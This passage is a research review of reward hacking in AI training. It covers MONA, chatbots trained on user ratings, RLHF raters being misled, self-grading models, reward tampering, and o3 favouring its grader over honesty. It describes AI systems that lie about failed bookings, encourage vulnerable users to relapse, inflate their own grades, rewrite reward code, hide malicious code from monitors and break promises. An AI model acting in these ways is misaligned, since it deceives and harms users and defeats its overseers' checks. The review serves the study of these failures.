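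The coding task also had a single-step hack, in which the agent could write a program that listed the right answer to each of its ten tests. The agent sometimes did this, but the program became so long that the length penalty outweighed the benefit. This simple fix supports the designers' view that single-step hacks are easier to prevent. That view fits persuasion less well, because an evaluator who has just been persuaded may not notice that anything needs fixing.

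One reader of the announcement asked whether the agent would learn actions that look good to its evaluators but accomplish little. A co-author thought this unlikely for agents less capable than people. If an inattentive evaluator approves clicking on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the evaluator can approve going back at the next step. The agent would waste some clicks but still book the table. That answer holds only if the evaluator's mistakes are accidental, because an agent able to exploit the evaluator could cause the same mistake repeatedly.

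### Why short-sighted training may not be enough

An agent might still carry out a multi-step hack even if training gives it no incentive to do so. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look good to the evaluator. The agent might also have goals that differ from its reward, perhaps as an accident of training, and act now in a way that commits it to pursuing them later. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern, though not an inevitable outcome.

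*Open Problems with Myopia* describes how an agent that cares only about its reward in the present episode could still act as if it cared about other episodes. Suppose the agent can press one of two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives the agent a reward of 1. The second gives it −1 and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. Considered alone, the first button is better. But if the agent expects the next agent to reason the same way, it may treat pressing the second button as a sign that it will receive 10 too, for a net gain of 9. The agents would then cooperate across episodes even though each cares only about its own reward. Evidential decision theory applies the same kind of reasoning to an agent and its copy.

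### The cost in performance

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary RL agent with the same feedback, because it does not maximize total reward. Whether it also does worse work depends on the reward function. In the coding task, the agent with the lower measured reward wrote better programs. In Go, where the reward is exact, MONA would probably prevent an agent from learning AlphaGo's famous move, because a human evaluator would not have approved of it.

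Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They recommended better monitoring first, and described MONA as preparation for systems far more capable than people.

The MONA paper makes an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. Training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to avoid detection, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria. In the paper's example, an agent told to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, but a scanner detects the malicious code. If ordinary RL penalizes the agent for each detection, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA should not teach this, because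 compressing the code does not make the action look more useful to the evaluator.

A co-author justified the advice in the comments on the announcement by saying that little serious reward hacking was going on at the time. That is no longer true. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely write the expected test results into their programs, train on test data and play down problems in order to score well. This does not necessarily strengthen the case for MONA, because MONA does nothing about writing in the expected results, a single-step hack that the length penalty discouraged in the coding task.

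### Reception since 2025

Google DeepMind (2025) included MONA that April in its public account of its preparations for very capable AI, as a way to keep an AI system's long-term planning understandable to people. By then the core team had moved on to other work, according to a co-author's reply to a reader who asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. The researchers had tried more realistic tasks but found it very hard at the time to get any multi-step RL working on language models.

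Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still present MONA as an alternative to making the evaluator stronger. They list no follow-up experiments, and the team responsible for that area now works mostly on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a weaker judge.

Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* that almost every reward function in the research literature will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. Byrnes starts from the fact that an evaluator can penalize only the lies it catches, so training may teach an agent to avoid being caught. MONA shortens the time over which an agent can gain reward from such deception, but its evaluator can still miss lies within each step.

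A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a more practical doubt, which was that they expected developers to train over much longer stretches of work as AI progresses. That would give ordinary RL more room to find multi-step hacks, but developers would also lose more by giving up the reward from long-term results. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, expected developers to train agents on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. Shah's default prediction was that such an agent would learn to hack its reward in whatever ways raise its score by the end of that period.

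## Language models trained on user ratings

User ratings appeal to chatbot developers because they are free, arrive continuously and show what users like. But the chatbot can influence the person who rates it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a language model learns when it has this influence. The chatbot in the experiment could not access the program that computed its reward, so it could raise its reward only by improving the user's opinion of its replies. This makes the experiment the clearest test so far of the hard problem of wireheading.

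### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developer had already trained it to avoid giving harmful advice. A second copy of the model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot towards the thumbs-up replies and away from the thumbs-down ones. They then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

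Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice. The situations covered four kinds of conversation.

In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft and gave high ratings to replies that supported it, so the chatbot learned to encourage it. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling medicine from work to pay for tickets, the trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to avoid notice.

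In the booking conversations, users asked for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always returned an error that users could not see, and they tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

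In the advice conversations, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers programmed users who tried it to have a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users tried the harmful activity.

In the political conversations, the chatbot often agreed with users even before training. Afterwards it strongly endorsed whatever they believed, including extreme views.

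The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because new tactics could arise only through random variation in the chatbot's replies, and the model's earlier safety training made harmful tactics less likely. They saw the same pattern in three sizes of another model, Gemma 2, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, since real booking tools usually work and harmful choices often end badly. Repeatedly training a chatbot on real users would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. Their experiment therefore shows that this behaviour can develop, but not how often it would.

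### When only a few users are susceptible

Many people seeking help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. The researchers therefore ran another version of therapy talk with two kinds of user. Susceptible users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The other users, whose profiles described them as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating almost everyone else properly.

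A small example shows why so few users can be enough. Suppose a susceptible user gives encouragement a 9 and sound advice a 4, while other users give them a 2 and an 8. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the average ratings are:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages susceptible users and advises the rest | 8.02 |

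Treating users differently gains only 0.1 per conversation, but it is still the highest-scoring option. A chatbot that could not tell users apart would gain from encouragement only if more than 55 percent of them were susceptible.

Follow-up experiments tested how the chatbot might tell susceptible users from others. In one, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use profiles that described users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another experiment, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with other users.

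Harm aimed at a small group is hard to find by checking average behaviour. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users often scored no worse than the original model, and the chatbot trained with 2 percent susceptible users showed no difference.

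The researchers also had a trained chatbot write private notes before replying. One user had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job. In its notes, the chatbot argued that a small dose would help him keep working, and that it had to validate his beliefs so that he would return. When the researchers gave the same man the profile of an independent user, the chatbot warned him about relapsing.

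These notes are weak evidence of a plan to manipulate. The model wrote them under repeated instructions to explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. The notes almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who may construct elaborate arguments for something they already want to do.

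### Safety training and a judge

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into the training data, where they made up as much as three quarters of the data in some runs. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the harmful behaviour was decreasing.

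The researchers' other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. They gave it a general instruction in one version, a list of written principles in another, and a five-point harm scale in a third. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

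In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, and the judge often failed to flag this as a problem. The judge had all the information it needed, because its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. As with any weak monitor, training then favours harmful behaviour that the judge fails to catch.

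MONA would not help much either in therapy talk or the political conversations, where a single reply earns its rating immediately.

### Gaming or tampering

Everitt and colleagues' definition of feedback tampering covers a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving good ratings for something that does not benefit them. Williams and colleagues called the behaviour in their experiment feedback gaming, because they thought their chatbot was exploiting faults in how users already gave ratings, not lastingly changing the users' preferences or values. They accept that the behaviour could also be described mathematically as feedback tampering.

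Their distinction fits some of the learned behaviours better than others:

| Behaviour | What it changes in the user | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting a temptation | Possibly nothing, since the user already wanted approval | Feedback gaming |
| Agreeing about politics | Possibly nothing, since the user already held the view | Feedback gaming |
| Reporting a false booking | What the user believes has happened | Input tampering |
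| Talking the user out of a booking | What the user wants to do | Feedback tampering, if the change lasts |
| Hiding the risks of smoking | What the user does and how they rate later replies | Feedback tampering, if the change lasts |

The advice conversations are the hardest to describe as gaming, because the chatbot's first reply affects what the user does, which in turn affects the later ratings. A tampering agent would use the same causal path. The experiment can't show whether the change lasts, because each simulated user is gone after at most two exchanges. A chatbot trained this way never talks to the same user again, so it cannot get higher ratings by changing someone over several months.

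The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges. Training became unstable, and they found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with training on one or two exchanges. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improve.

In the formal taxonomy, which term applies depends on whether the designer treats the user's mood as part of the world or as part of the scoring rule. A practical test could avoid this question by having people rate a fixed set of replies before and after several weeks with an assistant, and comparing their ratings with those of people who had not used it. If only the assistant's own replies received inflated ratings, it would be exploiting an existing weakness. If its users also began to rate the fixed set differently, it would have changed how they judge.

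### Human raters with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real people. The researchers trained two language models with RLHF, using automatic stand-ins for human ratings. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, the language model received a reward when its program passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

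Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
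|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the models' answers after training, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. Each reading question had only two answers, so a 58.5 percent error rate is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

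The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The programming model learned to write code that was hard to follow, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and faulty programs could pass all of them. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

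When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct answers, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The results show that the models' answers became harder to judge after RLHF. The researchers describe this as weakening people's ability to evaluate, but they did not test whether raters became worse at judging anything else. The experiment is therefore evidence that training exploited a weakness in the raters, not that it lastingly changed them. It also doesn't show that the models intended to mislead anyone, since training could favour convincing wrong answers without such an intention.

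The two 2024 experiments complement each other. Wen and colleagues used real people, but their models had no information about individual raters and could exploit only weaknesses that many raters shared. The chatbot in the other experiment had some information about each user and could adapt to them, but its users were simulated.

### The 2025 ChatGPT rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and within days it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

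According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the existing signals for matters such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

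An extra training signal that does no visible harm at a low weight can reverse a model's behaviour when its relative weight grows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. The flattering reply therefore scores higher once w exceeds one third.

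OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. A model that had learned to win approval without being more useful could therefore do well in both training and testing. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user response, and later called this the wrong decision.

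The episode is most likely a case of exploited weakness, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of user ratings from the other changes, so the rollback is not a controlled test of training on user ratings. It also did not report measuring lasting changes in users. The problem became obvious within days partly because it affected the model's ordinary behaviour. If the model had flattered only a small group of susceptible users, as in the simulated therapy conversations, OpenAI might have found the problem much harder to notice.

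OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This change could discourage advice that users like at first and later regret. But training a model on long-term satisfaction could also reward it for making users easier to satisfy. MONA removes this kind of incentive. The incentive would matter less if OpenAI used long-term satisfaction only to check a finished model.

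### Conversations that users like and may regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for a risk they call disempowerment. A conversation carried this risk if it could give users false beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Anthropic puts the rate of severe risk at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

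In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings varied with the kind of harm. They were below average when users had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and then said they regretted it, and when users seemed to have adopted value judgements that were not their own. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average.

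A developer who measures long-term satisfaction by asking for a rating later could therefore detect a message that the user regrets, but not a false belief that the user still holds.

The false beliefs come closest to feedback tampering, because a conversation may change what someone believes, and that person then approves of the conversation. But the study can't establish that this happened. Some users may already have held the belief and liked hearing Claude agree. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations separately, so they could not track how a person's judgement changed over time. They also had no ratings of the replies Claude might have given instead.

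In Anthropic's interpretation, users "are not being passively manipulated". They often asked Claude to judge their partners or write their messages, and accepted the results with little resistance. The evidence therefore points mainly to an exploitable weakness, and perhaps to a genuine wish to let someone else decide. It does not show that Claude had learned to exploit that weakness to earn better ratings.

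Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which reply people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The model's scores did not show the clear preference found in users' thumbs ratings, but using them did not correct the problem either.

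Some users recognize flattery and test for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots, gave it deliberately bad business ideas, or asked the same question in different ways. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, looked for affirmation and found it helpful. The study cannot show how common either group is, because people who discuss sycophancy on Reddit are not typical users. But it supports the assumption that users differ in what they reward, which is why a chatbot can get higher ratings by treating them differently.

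### Preferences that people do not remember

Raters can also be unreliable when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI replies and explain their choices. In four trials per person, Wu secretly swapped the replies before the explanation, presenting the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One person chose a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the other reply for its accuracy, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

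This does not mean that 91 percent of ordinary ratings are wrong, because Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, and a normal rating system would have saved the original choice. The participants may also have had weak preferences. They agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1 percent of the time, and guessing would have given about 50 percent.

The 91 percent figure is therefore evidence of unreliable judgement, not of manipulation by an AI system. But it suggests how manipulation might work. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had chosen one of two faces, and then accepted the other as their choice, went on to favour it in later choices. In another experiment, secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. An assistant that misreported a user's earlier preferences might be able to change the user's later ratings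 in the same way, which would be feedback tampering.

Replacing human raters with language models would not necessarily help. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred a reply they had actually rejected. Nine of them accepted the false claim in no more than 1.5 percent of trials, but they could still see their earlier answers. When Wu initially asked the models for only their choice, without reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. In another test, Wu reported the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds. The median model did so 91.4 percent of the time.

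A developer may not notice that ratings have become unreliable. Wu trained reward models on data with some labels reversed. Reversing 10 percent of them lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 replies worked no better than choosing at random. But the chosen reply's score still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the replies kept improving.

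### What developers say about using ratings

OpenAI did not promise in either of its two accounts to stop training on user ratings, which it described as often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to hold back models with behavioural problems even when users seemed to like them. These were its plans in spring 2025, and its training may have changed since.

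In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues wrote that human feedback still played a central part in this stage of training, alongside synthetic data based on written principles. Human feedback here includes feedback from paid raters as well as users. They warned that using thumbs ratings to train preference models could create bad incentives, and suggested training on longer-term outcomes and on whether a reply supports the user's own judgement.

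*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another developer's test on a working chatbot whose users could mark replies with a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. They tested three versions, each on at least a million prompts. Giving the predictions more weight produced more Love reactions, but the version with the highest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye. The researchers found this problem by reading the replies, because the rising number of reactions did not reveal it.

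*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a search system that trains its language model on what users do online. Part of the reward is likes minus dislikes, divided by the total of page views and clicks. This part can rise when a wrong answer pleases users who don't check it.

Williams and colleagues advise against training on user feedback but expect companies to continue because it is profitable. They point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on such feedback. The replies in one case resembled those in their experiment, and they suggest that training to increase engagement could be the reason, but they could not test this.

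## Language models that grade themselves

Some training methods have a language model judge its own work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes its own answers to produce data for further training. If a model's verdict also sets its reward, the model can raise that reward without doing better work or persuading anybody. This is a version of the easy problem of wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested it on two small models.

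### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting first worked out when manipulation yields more reward than honest work. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Some action always produces a reward of 1, and the agent can take it at every step. Honest work yields at most r per step on average, where r is less than 1. If γ is again the weight of each step relative to the one before, an agent that always manipulates its reward receives a total of 1/(1 − γ), the same as the hedonistic agent that edits its own utility function.

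An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever earns most receives at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating therefore earns at least 1 − r more. With r at 0.8 and γ at 0.9, manipulating earns 10 and starting with an honest step earns at most 9.8. The result holds even when γ is 0, so training the agent to be short-sighted would not remove the incentive.

In the experiment, the model wrote an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1. A model that always writes 1 earns the maximum reward, regardless of the quality of its answer. The proof identifies the best policy for such a reward but doesn't show that training will produce it.

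Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the Selfgrade condition, the model graded itself, and that grade was its reward. In the Honest condition, the model graded itself in response to the same prompt, but an external score set the reward. In the Control condition, the model did not grade itself, and the external score set the reward.

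When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and close to zero or negative when the grade did not.

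The 0.55 may overstate how overconfident the models were. The external score for summaries, ROUGE, measures how much of their wording matches a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a model that grades it highly may be using a different scale. The gap between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence because the two conditions differed only in what set the reward, though part of it may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades.

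Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst for summaries because honest work on an ambiguous task has a lower expected reward, which makes a guaranteed reward of 1 more attractive. Another, simpler reason is that inflation can't exceed 1 minus the external score, so a task the model already does well leaves little room for it.

Mistral still scored 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may collect reward from both good work and manipulation. But in this condition, being right earned nothing unless the model graded right answers higher than wrong ones, so Mistral may just have kept an ability it had before training.

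Taking the reward from an external score removed the incentive to inflate grades. Having a frozen copy of the model grade the answers would be closer to Dewey's remedy, because changes in how the model grades could not then raise its reward. Training could still exploit the copy's errors, as it exploited those of Opryshko and colleagues' frozen reward model.

### The objection that reward is not a goal

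The experiment does not show that either model wanted reward. It used REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. The grades were the rewards, so training made high grades more common. A model that did not know it was in training would have changed in the same way.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) bases a general objection on this point. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not include any thought about reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing at the time, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no evident reason to press it, because training has never strengthened a habit of seeking button presses.

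Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Selecting agents for high reward does not necessarily produce a reward optimizer. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make that their main aim.

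Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy don't settle the matter either. In the method Turner discusses, the value of a distant reward spreads back through the agent's estimates until the agent travels to collect it. By that logic, a person would have to cross the world to take a drug they had never tried. But real agents don't explore every action. Turner suggests keeping a robot away from its reward button until the robot understands what pressing it would do. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish could then foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about, and refuse to press it.

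This resembles Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goal, and it has the same drawback. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, said that such an AI might still seize the button to stop people from changing its values. Pope classed this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the programmers would lose control of the button either way.

Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without planning through a model of the world, so it does not cover agents that plan using a learned prediction of reward, like those that learn to step on the parameter tiles in rocks and diamonds. Turner also left open what happens when RL starts from a language model trained on a great deal of text about the world.

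### What feedback can and cannot penalize

A commenter on Demski's 2017 write-up raised the same objection to both the easy and the hard problem. The commenter argued that both rest on the mistaken idea that an RL agent aims at reward, and on treating human judgement as something to query when developers could instead train good values into the agent. The commenter was confident that skilful use of human feedback would do this.

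Demski agreed that it is not true by definition that RL agents seek to control their reward, and called that claim a false explanation of why wireheading is a concern. In Demski's view, the real problem is that feedback cannot penalize a model for tracking the process that produces the feedback, because such a model predicts reward at least as well as any equally competent alternative.

Suppose a grader scores 1,000 tasks and makes a mistake on 20. A model that always does what the designer intended earns reward on 980. A model that works out what the grader will accept can earn reward on all 1,000. If the designer corrects the grader's mistakes, the two models tie. More accurate feedback can remove the second model's advantage, but it never makes the first model score higher than the second.

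The commenter replied that the timing of rewards matters as well as their accuracy. If an agent comes to care about making diamonds before it knows that it is in training, it will already be earning high reward when it finds out. Further training may then do little to strengthen any interest in reward. In an extreme case, the agent could set its own learning rate to zero, after which no feedback could change it. The commenter also described an agent's motives as influences on behaviour that past rewards have strengthened or weakened, not as rival predictions of reward.

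Demski disagreed, with low confidence. Some theory of large neural networks suggests that many possible ways of behaving are present from the start, and that each training example pushes the network in much the same direction no matter when it appears. If so, the order of the examples would matter little. Demski thought this might be more true of language models than of other RL agents, and granted that locking in the right values early might prevent some failures.

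### The case for intervention

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a stronger claim in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, published in 2022. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience then fits two explanations, that its reward is the number on the box or that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

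A small chance that the camera matters can justify this test. Suppose the box usually shows 0.7, the agent thinks the camera explanation has a 1 percent chance of being right, and it has 1,000 steps left. The agent gives up at most 0.7 by spending one step on the test. If the camera explanation is right, it can earn an extra 0.3 at nearly every later step, so the average gain from testing is about 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 3. After a successful test, the agent also has a reason to stop people from removing the paper.

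The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does, and that it plans rationally, including about what is worth learning. It also assumes that the agent does not start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended, and that it loses little by testing that explanation. Concluding that such an agent would be dangerous also requires assuming that some way of securing the reward exists and that the agent could overcome people who tried to prevent it.

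Turner would reject the premise that training produces an agent that plans to maximize reward. Turner's essay accepts that AIXI, an idealized agent built to maximize reward, would take over its reward, but denies that real systems approach AIXI as they improve. *When is reward ever the optimization target* relays a counterargument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Demski's point requires less than either side's argument. It requires only that the training process cannot distinguish a reward-tracking model from an obedient one, not that an agent plans experiments on its reward.

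### From flattery to a reward file

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks occasionally rewrote their own reward function. In the first task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist of its own work. The researchers then gave the model a new task in which it had access to the code that computed its reward. It altered that code in a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials, although nobody had trained it to. A model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never altered the code.

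Turner takes the low rate as support for the objection, because the model nearly always left an obviously faulty reward function alone. But Denison and colleagues' result also shows that training on small dishonest acts can, in rare cases, lead to a kind of tampering that the training never rewarded. Training the model to stop the early forms of gaming reduced the later tampering but did not eliminate it. The frequencies are weak evidence about current systems, which have had far more RL.

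### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Turner also distinguishes two things that people call reward hacking. In the first, a model completes the task in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected test results into its program. In the second, a model pursues the reward signal for its own sake. Turner considers nearly all the cheating seen in language models to be of the first kind. Observers often cannot tell the two apart from behaviour alone, because both models earn the same reward. A model's written statement that it wants a high reward is also inconclusive, since the model may just mean that it wants to do well.

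To learn more about a model's motives, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed its beliefs about what its grader rewards and observed what it did. The grader is the process, usually automated, that scores the model's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

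They did this by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and papers. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize that as a test. In one experiment, the documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite style. A second copy of the model read documents with the two preferences exchanged. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

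(rate of f when the grader wants f and users do not) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader does not)

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preferences over users' preferences. The documents had to describe the two as conflicting because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. In one comparison, the model trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 percentage points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which had to overcome the model's existing tendency to favour the grader,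 rather than to a fault in the method.

They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during RL aimed at improving its abilities. These versions had received no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on, while its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

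Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, but that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
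|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the same 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it much more dishonest. They did make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also read that its developer's leaders wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

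Training on ordinary cheating also increased the tendency. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests. On one coding-style choice, the original model shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 points, and the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results are hard to explain if RL strengthens only fixed habits such as "finish the task", because the late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed. But the results do not show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. The promise-breaking model also did not have to choose between the task and the reward, because it believed that finishing the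 task would earn the reward.

### Other frontier models

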